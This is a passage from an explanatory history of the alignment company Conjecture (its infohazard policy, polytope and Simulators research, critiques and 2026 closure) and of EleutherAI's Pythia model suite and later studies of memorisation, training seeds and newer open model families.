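Leahy and colleagues reported that by November 2022 many people had praised Conjecture's policy on sharing information, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, though they knew of one that had done so privately. In April 2023 Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small group doing theoretical alignment research. In *Orthogonal*, Leake called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" for sharing information internally, and planned to publish the group's work in unlisted posts by default.

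Conjecture was not the first alignment group to keep its research private. The much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made non-disclosure its default for new research in 2018. Anthropic also had a formal review for infohazards, though it had published less about how the process worked. Conjecture's policy was new in that anyone could read the rules and copy them. One of the main benefits Conjecture had hoped for was that organisations would find it easier to confide in one another, but this required several of them to adopt the policy, and others did not.

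## What did Conjecture research, and why did it close?

Conjecture first studied the inner workings of neural networks and what kind of thing a language model is. In 2023 it turned to a plan for building AI out of steps that people can follow. Its leaders harshly criticized the early research, and some outsiders were harsher still. The company announced its closure in March 2026.

### The polytope lens

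A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

To explain a network, researchers have to choose which parts of it to explain. Single neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in a version of GPT-2, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

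Many researchers therefore study directions instead. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one to one part of another, and the size of the activations along it is supposed to show how strongly a feature is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The overlap produces false signals, but ReLU can remove the weak ones. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, they can switch on a later neuron for cars, while the later neurons for clocks and dumbbells get too little input.

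Black and colleagues thought this view was incomplete, because the effect of ReLU depends on the size of the activations as well as their direction. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations had not changed.

They proposed describing a network by the regions into which it divides its inputs. For example, a very small network might take one number, *x*, and have two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 1), with an output equal to the first minus twice the second. The first neuron switches on when *x* passes 0 and the second when *x* passes 1, so they divide the inputs into three intervals.

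| Input | Neurons switched on | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 0 | Neither | 00 | 0 |
| 0 < *x* ≤ 1 | The first | 10 | *x* |
| *x* > 1 | Both | 11 | 2 − *x* |

Within each interval, the network follows a single straight-line rule. But if *x* triples from 0.5 to 1.5, the output is 0.5 again, because *x* has moved into an interval with a different rule. The code in the table, which Black and colleagues call a spline code, records which neurons are on. The code 01 never occurs, since *x* cannot be above 1 and below 0 at once.

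Real networks have many more inputs. One layer of InceptionV1 that the team studied takes 40,768 numbers, so the boundaries are flat surfaces in a space of 40,768 dimensions and the regions are many-sided shapes called polytopes. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they cross earlier ones. Two polytopes that share a boundary differ in the state of only one neuron, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues suggested that a "feature", as researchers use the term, might be a group of neighbouring polytopes.

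### What the experiments found

If they were right, small regions of activation space should each have one meaning, even if a direction running through several of them has more than one. The team gathered activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small running on text from EleutherAI's Pile, then used an algorithm to group those that lay close together. Judging by eye, they found that most groups had a single meaning. Some InceptionV1 groups contained one kind of animal, and some GPT-2 groups contained strings of DNA letters or words for a particular emotional state. Grouping the spline codes also worked, although a code only records which neurons are on. One group contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for patients in medical trials.

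This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as one reader pointed out when the work appeared online, almost any theory of neural networks would predict that similar inputs produce similar activations. It would have been more surprising if the activations along a single polysemantic direction had fallen into clean groups. The team also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small, and most of these also seemed to have a single meaning, which fits the older view.

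In a second experiment, the team tested whether boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two sets of activations. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between classes, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew in the layers nearer the output. There was no such difference in an untrained network. This is the paper's best evidence, because every ReLU network has polytopes, but in this one training had arranged them partly by meaning.

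The team also expected a direction to change its meaning where it crossed many boundaries. The results only partly supported this prediction. When they scaled activations down towards zero, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway. When they scaled activations up, however, the network's answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

A more basic difficulty, Black and colleagues admitted, was that nobody knew how to use polytopes to split an activation into parts that could be studied separately, as researchers can hope to do with directions. When a reader asked how the method would find what photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck, the team replied that this was one of the main questions they would have to answer before polytopes could be really useful. In the paper, they say they are "not sure" whether the gains are worth the extra complexity.

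### Does it apply to language models?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the polytope idea suited transformers, the type of network used in GPT models. Before each layer of a transformer reads its input, an operation called LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers and rescales the result to a standard size. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2). Rescaling preserves a feature that is a direction, but it could push a feature that is a polytope into a different polytope, and the amount of rescaling depends on every other feature present. Nanda thought training should therefore favour meaningful directions.

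The team agreed that this seemed reasonable, and said they had not thought much about LayerNorm. They added that a network can have both. For example, if every boundary passes through zero, each polytope extends outwards forever and is in effect a set of directions. They still thought that each layer did something that directions alone could not explain. Nanda answered that the direction view had never required the whole network to be linear, only that each layer turn meaningful directions into new meaningful directions. He added that any ReLU network, even a random one, works on polytopes, and that what mattered was whether polytopes made a network easier to understand.

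A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, explains that LayerNorm places every input on the surface of a sphere. Two inputs that differ only in size land on the same point, so the next block of neurons treats them identically, which removes the problem of scaling for those blocks. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because the post uses "monosemantic" to mean receiving the same mathematical transformation, not necessarily having one meaning to a person. A commenter noted that when a feature is active alongside others, those others can still push the input across a boundary, and the author agreed.

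Conjecture went on to study LayerNorm itself. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* argues that researchers overlook the operation because it isn't supposed to compute anything. In a toy example, a network with only linear steps and normalisation, and no ReLU, learned to separate two tangled classes of points almost completely.

The original paper had also left transformers and smooth alternatives to ReLU as open problems. For smooth functions, Sharkey pointed readers to earlier mathematical work in which the boundaries are blurred and a neuron can be partly on.

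### Simulators

Conjecture's most popular research was *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about what kind of thing a GPT model is. It was published under janus, a pseudonym that two people shared.

janus argued that such a model is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with goals or a tool that answers questions, which is how people often describe it. Training teaches the model to continue any text plausibly, so it must be able to imitate whatever might have produced that text. If the prompt looks like a doctor's letter, the model continues as a doctor would, but the same weights can produce a conspiracy theorist when given a different prompt. janus called these temporary characters and processes "simulacra" and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no aims of their own.

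The distinction matters for safety because it is easy to confuse the character with the model. A polite answer is evidence about the character the prompt produced, and another prompt might produce a much less pleasant one. The distinction also makes it harder to ask sensibly what GPT wants, since a model without goals can still imitate someone who has them.

One reader called the essay the most important conceptual advance of 2022. But a person who knew some of Conjecture's founders from EleutherAI's early days thought the central idea dated from 2021 or before, and that another year at Conjecture had not made it technically good enough. Leahy and colleagues hoped the essay had sharpened people's intuitions about GPT models, but said more experienced alignment researchers, who already had such intuitions, had not found it helpful. They regretted spending months on what was mainly a single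 essay.

A later post in the series blamed RLHF for "mode collapse", in which a model keeps giving nearly the same answer. The post needed a correction because OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model in question. The people behind janus left Conjecture in late 2022.

### Refine

Conjecture also tried to produce new researchers. Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to help people develop alignment research programmes radically different from existing ones. Its five participants wrote about their progress in public posts.

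Most Refine participants said that the main benefit was spending time among alignment researchers and better understanding why the problem is hard. Refine did not produce the new research programmes Conjecture had wanted, or at least not ones that were different enough, and Conjecture decided not to run it again in the foreseeable future. Conjecture did better at hosting other people's training. By November 2022 it was acting as financial sponsor for ARENA, a training programme, and for a London group of MATS fellows, which Leahy and colleagues called "a bright spot".

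### The verdict of November 2022

Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published their assessment of Conjecture on 23 November 2022, eight months after it started. They wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They said that its research had not made networks easier to interpret and that its work with other organisations had not slowed AI capabilities relative to safety.

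They judged a piece of interpretability research by whether it let people do something they could not do before. By this test, they considered the practical value of polytopes "negligible", and they thought they had spent too long polishing the paper. They had similar doubts about a post on how a capable AI might defeat interpretability tools, because it described a problem without solving anything technical. They credited Shimi's epistemology team, which studied how alignment research should proceed, with clarifying the company's strategy, but said it had mostly pointed at the hard problem. They were proud of the software the engineers had built for running and studying large models, but did not count it as progress on alignment.

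This was a demanding standard for a company less than a year old. Few research groups solve much in eight months, and the founders said they wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works". But they expected AGI soon, so they could not accept the normal pace of science.

Because of the assessment, Conjecture decided to concentrate on one research plan instead of many small bets. Its researchers replaced long projects with short ones, often lasting about two weeks, and the interpretability team reported learning more in two months this way than in the previous six. Conjecture also decided to publish faster and accept that some of the results would be "stupid". It had held work back partly from fear of embarrassment, and conversations with other researchers had persuaded it that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of useful knowledge. The new approach was close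 to how people had shared results on EleutherAI's server, except that Conjecture would still keep secret anything it considered an infohazard.

Nanda, commenting on the assessment by Leahy and colleagues, strongly supported the new approach to publishing. He thought a day's work in interpretability could often produce something worth a rough post, and that fear of someone else publishing first discouraged academics from sharing such results. Alex Flint, another reader, was less sure about the short projects. He thought people who had made real progress on alignment had done it by thinking about the problem for a long time, and asked how the team chose what to work on every two weeks.

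Pace worried about the company's products but was otherwise pleasantly surprised. He had expected, with 87% probability, that the team would be less competent at alignment than it turned out to be. But he disliked its new interest in cooperating with other labs, which he feared would discourage people from telling each other frankly that their work was dangerous. Nanda disagreed, arguing that people with serious moral differences can often achieve more together if they don't voice every criticism.

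The short projects included a study of LayerNorm, an analysis of language models' weight matrices, and early work on sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers later adopted widely.

### Cognitive Emulation

In 2023 Conjecture presented its new plan, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which aimed to build AI systems that reason roughly as people do and have known limits on their abilities. A CoEm system would reach its answer through a series of bounded steps, each of which a person could understand and check, whereas an ordinary large model may give a good answer for reasons nobody can follow.

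If a company wanted to choose a supplier, a large model might simply name one, while a system built on Conjecture's principle would list the requirements, compare each offer with them, work out the costs and then make a recommendation. A person could inspect every stage and, if the recommendation were bad, find the step that went wrong. The approach resembles process-based supervision, in which developers judge how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

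The approach was attractive partly because developers might not need to understand everything inside a large network. If each component did only a small, familiar job, they could trust the whole system without solving interpretability. One supporter imagined that the leading laboratories might eventually have powerful AI they did not trust, and would then want a way to break it into smaller parts they could trust.

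CoEm has serious difficulties, though. If its components are language models, each is still a black box, and a readable list of steps is useful only if those steps determine the answer. Breaking up the work may also make the system less capable, in which case customers will prefer a single black-box model. Conjecture needed to limit CoEm enough to make it safe while keeping it competitive enough to sell.

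Outsiders could not easily judge whether Conjecture had a solution. It was withholding technical details under its infohazard policy, and by June 2023 it had not answered readers who asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind its plan. The acquaintance from EleutherAI's early days said the company seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely by itself and would benefit from outside experts.

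Conjecture's first product, a speech-to-text tool called Verbalize released in early 2023, did not test the idea either. Critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products.

The change of plan also led much of the company's interpretability team to leave, including Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders and went on to Apollo Research. The field kept growing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out its unsolved questions, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, including Biderman.

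### The critique of 2023

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They advised most people to work elsewhere, and they advised funders not to give Conjecture more money until it had dealt with the critics' concerns.

The critics thought all of Conjecture's research together fell short of the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They complained that its posts rarely made clear how confident the writers were, and that the evidence looked cherry-picked. They preferred the work of Redwood Research, another alignment group that had hired many people without research experience. They also thought Conjecture had grown too fast, reaching at least 22 staff before it had a promising direction, and that its leaders had too little experience to train those staff.

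The critics also pointed out that in 2019, as a student, Leahy had claimed to have reproduced GPT-2 when his model was much weaker, though he later admitted the error publicly. They said that he had changed his mind more than once about releasing models, and that he had helped speed up the AI race by founding EleutherAI. They also alleged that Conjecture described its priorities differently to investors and to alignment researchers, and exaggerated its standing when it spoke to governments. They based these last claims on confidential sources, so readers could not check them.

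The critics also wanted a stronger check on the founders' power. They suggested giving voting control to an independent board once the company reached a certain value, or if AGI seemed close.

Conjecture called the document a "hit piece". It said the critics had used private discussions from August 2022 between the company and about 15 people who advised on grants for the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Bankman-Fried's exchange. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material came from public information and their own opinions, but they removed some details and softened the tone. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already admitted this. It thought the real dispute was over strategy, because it opposed the companies trying to build superintelligence while many people in AI safety worked with them or for them.

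Several people with no connection to the company also objected to the criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, had his own doubts about CoEm but thought the critics were far too confident. He argued that Conjecture had been looking for a rare big success, and that most such attempts fail. He also thought it made little sense to fault many of its posts for not being finished papers, since Conjecture had labelled them as preliminary. He knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of its work on weight matrices and sparse autoencoders. Current and former staff had also told him that Leahy was open with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction.

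Rohin Shah of DeepMind was unconvinced, and asked how funders should decide which groups to support if early results don't count. He persuaded Hobbhahn that advice against working somewhere should not need more evidence than advice in favour. The critics added that $10 million and a staff of about twenty were a lot to devote to speculation.

The objection about sparse autoencoders looks right in hindsight. The critics chose the infohazard policy, *Simulators* and the polytope paper as their detailed examples because Conjecture's leaders had been most excited about those in 2022. As a result, the critics gave little attention to the sparse autoencoder work, a quick project that turned out to matter more to the field than any of the three. But its success did not vindicate Conjecture's strategy, since by then the company had moved on to CoEm and the project's lead researcher had left.

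One reader also objected that the critique attributed to *Simulators* a claim about superintelligent characters that the essay doesn't make. A researcher at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, defended Leahy's expertise, saying that an adviser to governments needs to understand the problem and the range of opinion about it, and that Leahy understood both fairly well. The acquaintance from EleutherAI, who considered Leahy a friend, was not persuaded by the attacks on his character but shared some of the disappointment about the research, saying that only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, had been as good as they should have been.

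### The closure

In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing. He had led it for four years and left to become US director of ControlAI, a campaign group he had previously advised.

Money had been a problem from early on. By November 2022 the founders had concluded that alignment funders could not support the expansion they wanted. According to the 2023 critics, Conjecture then mostly failed to raise a large second round from investors sympathetic to AI safety, which pushed it towards ordinary venture capital and slowed its hiring. It had also lost many of its interpretability researchers and the people who wrote its best-known essay. But Conjecture stayed open for almost three more years, so these early troubles are not enough to explain why it closed when it did.

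## What is the Pythia model suite, and what has it shown?

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI trained so that researchers could study how such models learn. Conjecture's researchers mostly analysed finished networks, but Biderman wanted to watch networks develop, so her project released copies of the models saved throughout training, along with the text they had been trained on by each point. Researchers have used Pythia to study what models memorise, how word frequency affects accuracy, and how much the results of training depend on its random start. They still use it in late 2026, although its models are weak by current standards.

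Before releasing Pythia, EleutherAI had offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. EleutherAI recalled that within a week of Pythia's release on 16 December 2022, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written to say they were excited.

### A controlled experiment

The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The eight models trained on each dataset received the same text in the same order.

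The team saved 154 copies of each model. It saved the first before training began, the next ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and updates the model's weights once. Over 143,000 steps, this comes to 299,892,736,000 tokens, or about 300 billion, the same as for GPT-3. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models did not finish one pass through it. The version without duplicates has only 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

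Testing a single finished model can show what it learned, but not when or from which text. Pythia's 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models were trained on the same text, so if only the larger one can do something, the cause is probably its size. If an ability appears between two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers can look up the roughly 2 billion tokens used for training in between. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with different text to see what difference the change makes.

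No other public family of models allowed all of this in early 2023. Meta had not released the training data for its OPT models, and some sizes of BigScience's BLOOM had only eight checkpoints. EleutherAI's own earlier models differed from one another in code, training data and way of splitting text into tokens, though researchers often treated them as one family.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. For example, they used the same large batch of 2 million tokens for every model size, although the usual advice was that small models need smaller batches to train properly. The small models still trained without trouble, and the suite did about as well on standard tests as OPT and BLOOM models of similar size.

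### Why early posts say 19M to 13B

EleutherAI's second retrospective says the Pythia models range from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, and other early posts use names based on the same counts. These models were the same sizes as their successors, but EleutherAI renamed them on 20 January 2023 because it had changed how it counted parameters.

A language model has a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and Pythia models have a separate table that turns the final numbers back into tokens. In the smallest model, these tables hold about 51 million parameters and the rest of the network holds 19 million. Its old name was based on the parameter count without the tables, and its new name is based on the total. The number in the largest model's old name was too high even with the tables included, since that model has 11.3 billion parameters without them and about 12 billion with them.

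EleutherAI also replaced the original Pythia models on 31 March 2023. In the first version, three of the sizes used larger batches than the others, and the two largest models reduced the size of their weight updates on a slightly different schedule. That version had no checkpoints from the first thousand training steps. The team retrained the whole suite to remove these differences and repeated all its experiments. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card reports no difference in test scores between the versions, but anyone comparing early results should check which version each paper used.

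Including the repeat, the project took 544,280 GPU hours, or about 62 years on a single GPU. Stability AI paid for the training.

### Changing the pronouns

Biderman and colleagues ran three experiments to show what the suite could do. In one, they tested whether the wording of the training text causes gender bias. They took four models trained on data with duplicates removed, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total. They used the same documents but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this for the last 21% of training.

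The main measure of bias was WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different jobs. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it has no preference.

The change lowered the score at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias fell on this test too, most clearly in the larger models, while performance on a general reading test hardly changed.

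This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the original and altered runs started from the same weights and differed only in the pronouns. It is less convincing as a way to remove bias, since a model that prefers the opposite stereotype is still biased. The team also ran each change only once, and wondered whether the fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores came from the models or from a poor test.

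### Does it matter when a model reads something?

Language models can repeat passages from their training text word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's medical record. Several of the Pythia researchers expected models to memorise text more often if it appeared late in training, because there is less time left to integrate it with what the model has already learned. If so, developers could protect private text by placing it early in training.

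The team gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then went through the batches of 512 sequences in training order and counted the memorised sequences in each.

If memorised sequences turn up independently and at a steady rate, the number in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of two per batch, for example, about 14% of batches would contain none and 27% would contain exactly two. If the model memorised late text more often, more batches would have very low or very high counts than the Poisson distribution predicts. The real counts fitted the prediction very well, so Biderman and colleagues concluded that the order of the training data has little effect on memorisation.

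The Pythia paper suggests that developers put sensitive text at the beginning of training. An early checkpoint might then show that the model is memorising the text, and the developer could stop before paying for the rest of the run.

A follow-up study, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023), found that early checkpoints and smaller models were poor predictors of what the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. After about a sixth of training, the checkpoint had memorised only half of the sequences that the finished model would memorise from the text it had been trained on so far. After about 86% of training, it had memorised 92% of such sequences.

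Smaller models were no better at predicting what the large model would memorise. The large model had memorised 96% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had, but these made up only 20% of everything it had memorised. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised only 80% of the large model's sequences. A developer can therefore use a small model to identify some private passages that a larger one will probably memorise, but not to rule any out.

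Later work has qualified the finding about order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability models assign to their training text, rather than whether they can recite it exactly. Models assigned slightly higher probability to text seen later in training. The effect is too small to see in a single passage but clear over many.

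They used it to test whether one model derives from another. Suppose a company suspects that a rival's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. It can measure the probability the chatbot assigns to each passage in a sample of the model's training data, then check whether passages from later in training get higher probabilities. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the company can first subtract the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to them. Because the training order was random, an unrelated chatbot should show this trend only by chance.

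Pythia made a good test case because the order of its training text is public and each model has two versions. On the text used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model without duplicates, the trend appeared in that model but not in its twin, which was trained on its text in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested more than 40 modified versions of Pythia models and of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong trend by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

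This is consistent with the earlier result, because a passage can become a little more probable without the model being able to reproduce it. The advice to developers still holds, since moving a private passage to the start of training does not reliably prevent a model from memorising it. But a finished model does keep some trace of the order of its training text.

### How early does a model memorise?

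Exact repetition is also a crude measure of when memorisation happens, since a model that gets 31 of 32 tokens right counts as having memorised nothing. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked individual tokens instead. By step 10,000, or 7% of training, the 1-billion-parameter model could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in passages that the finished model would recite. For passages the finished model would not recite, the figure was a little over half as high.

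The researchers separated passages that occur more than five times in the Pile from rarer ones, because a model can sometimes recite a passage it has seen only once or twice. For each passage, they estimated how each part of a training step moved the model towards or away from reciting it. The effect depends on the size of the change to the weights, how sensitive the passage is to such changes, and how closely the direction of the change matches the one that would make the passage more probable.

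Each reading of a frequent passage pushed the model in a closely matching direction, but other text kept pushing it the other way, so the model needed repeated readings to keep the passage memorised. Other text had almost no effect on the memorisation of rare passages, which may explain how a few readings could be enough to memorise them. Eichin and colleagues also removed much of the memorisation from the finished model by altering a small set of weights, mostly in its lower layers.

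Their claim about timing is weaker for the rare passages. These became easier to predict than the comparison passages by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. A passage that appears five times at random places in the data has less than a 4% chance of having appeared by then. Most of the early difference must therefore come from something other than training on the passages themselves. They may be inherently easier to predict, or the model may have trained on similar ones.

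The study also found that between 10% and 20% of the passages the 2023 researchers had listed as memorised failed the same 32-token test when Eichin and colleagues repeated it. They suspect the cause is tiny numerical differences between computers, which can change one token and so make a passage fail.

### When word frequency starts to matter

A model answers some questions better than others partly because its training data covers them more often. In their third experiment, Biderman and colleagues tested when in training this effect begins. They gave the models multiplication problems such as "What is 24 times 7?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to that point. They then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of those numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth.

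The table gives the difference in percentage points when the prompt included four solved examples.

| Training step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 39,000 | 7 | 12 | 34 | 29 |
| 65,000 | 4 | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| 91,000 | 11 | 11 | 46 | 58 |
| 117,000 | 4 | 11 | 67 | 72 |
| 143,000 | 9 | 13 | 66 | 76 |

The gap grew to well over 60 points in the two larger models but stayed below 15 in the smaller ones. The smaller models got most of the problems wrong whether the number was common or rare, which left little room for a gap. The team found a similar pattern with trivia questions, for which they counted how often the names in a question and its answer appeared together.

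Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show the effect. Their multiplication results look more gradual, since the 12-billion-parameter model already had a gap of 29 points at step 39,000. The experiment also can't separate frequency from difficulty. Common numbers are often small or round, and 10 is easier to multiply than 87 regardless of how often a model has read either number. Changing how often certain numbers appear in the training data, as researchers did with pronouns, would be a better test.

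### The same training, ten times over

All three experiments used one training run for each combination of model size and dataset version. A model's initial weights and the order of its training documents are random, and both depend on a starting number called a seed, so a result from one run might be an accident of its seed. Biderman and colleagues knew this in 2023 but decided against extra runs because they estimated that a proper study with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

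In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) kept training costs down by using small Pythia models. They trained five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each, which produced 45 new runs and nearly 7,000 checkpoints. EleutherAI had added two of these sizes below the original range. With the existing runs, there are now ten versions of each size.

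Training was mostly stable across random seeds. Models of the same size reached similar scores and improved at about the same times. For example, they began to do better than random guessing at around step 1,000. The smaller models were also good predictors of how the larger ones would develop.

Models with similar scores could still give different answers, however. By the end of training, models that differed only in their random seed agreed at about 0.5 on two science tests, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher can therefore trust the overall score of one run more than its answer to any particular question.

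Two of the 50 runs went wrong, both at the 410-million-parameter size. Their errors jumped suddenly during training, and they finished with unusually low scores. The team could identify both by sorting checkpoints into stages according to simple statistics of their weights. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, but these two fell back to earlier stages and started to look abnormal long before their scores dropped.

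This would be valuable if it let a developer stop a bad run early, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably. Two failures are also too few to show that the method would detect others.

Scores on the gender bias tests varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to the tests, some of which are short or contain poor questions, than to real differences between the models. One of the tests was a version of CrowS-Pairs, so their result supports the doubts Biderman and colleagues had about it in the pronoun experiment.

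Other researchers now use the extra runs to check their own findings. For example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes ten seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed, at 29 points in training, to measure how closely their internal representations align.

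### What Pythia can't be used for

Pythia's models are small and poorly trained by today's standards. The largest does no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Researchers therefore can't use Pythia to study how models acquire abilities its models never developed, such as solving hard problems in many steps.

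The smallest Pythia models are too weak for some studies, even of basic skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models learn skills, excludes every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed so badly. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, so such a study can compare results across seeds at only that size.

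The models were also trained on far less text than newer ones. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 5.9 trillion training tokens for OLMo 2 and its successor Olmo 3, about twenty times as many as for Pythia. A pattern that appears in the first 300 billion tokens of training may not last through the next 5 trillion.

Pythia consists only of base models, which continue a text. EleutherAI did not train them further to follow instructions, refuse requests or behave like an assistant. Much of AI safety research is about that later training, so Pythia's checkpoints don't cover the stage that many safety researchers most want to study. Researchers can still use Pythia to study the networks themselves, and some have trained sparse autoencoders on the models for interpretability research.

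Pythia is not fully open. Its checkpoints leave out the optimizer's running averages of past adjustments, which help determine the next one. EleutherAI used these averages when it restarted training for the pronoun experiment, but Eichin and colleagues had to estimate them and could only simulate the original training steps. The Pile has also become awkward to share because of copyright complaints over Books3.

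### Newer open models

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) credits Pythia with creating the "blueprint" for open language models. Several groups now publish their data, code and checkpoints. Most have trained much better models than Pythia, but few have kept all the features that made it useful as an experiment.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal numbers into words, shows why researchers still choose Pythia. Much of the change happens around step 1,000, so the study needed many checkpoints from early in training. It used Pythia for the main experiment and OLMo 2 to test whether the results applied to a different design. Other model families had too few early checkpoints. TinyLlama's first, for example, comes after 5,000 steps, when the model has already trained on 10 billion tokens.

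| Family | Parameters | Training text in tokens | Checkpoints from initial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model, 11 of them before step 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | Some before step 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | Every 40,000 steps |
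| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion | Every 1,000 steps |

Olmo 3 is a better choice than Pythia for research on later training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes data and checkpoints from every stage, up to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers can trace this reasoning back to the training text. Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token, also comes with checkpoints from all its main training stages. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), these stages include instruction training and reinforcement learning, which Pythia lacks.

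Full release also lets outsiders repeat the work at a realistic scale. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, using different software and Google's own chips. Their version matched the original on text that neither had seen in training.

Olmicro is the closest thing to a direct successor to Pythia. Ai2 released it on 30 November 2026 and presented it as Pythia's approach applied to newer models. It has five model sizes and 1,707 checkpoints, and its models can process up to about 64,000 tokens at once. Ai2 can train the smallest model in about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university laboratory could afford to repeat the run with changes. The results of the four smaller models also predicted the largest model's average test score to within 0.3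 points.

Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest got more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Ai2 trained its larger Olmicro models on more text, with about 1,500 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1,900 for the largest. This is closer to how a company would train a range of models for sale. But when a larger Olmicro model does better, the reason could be its size or the extra text, so researchers who want to compare finished models that differ only in size still have a reason to use Pythia.

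## How did interpretability tools develop in the open?

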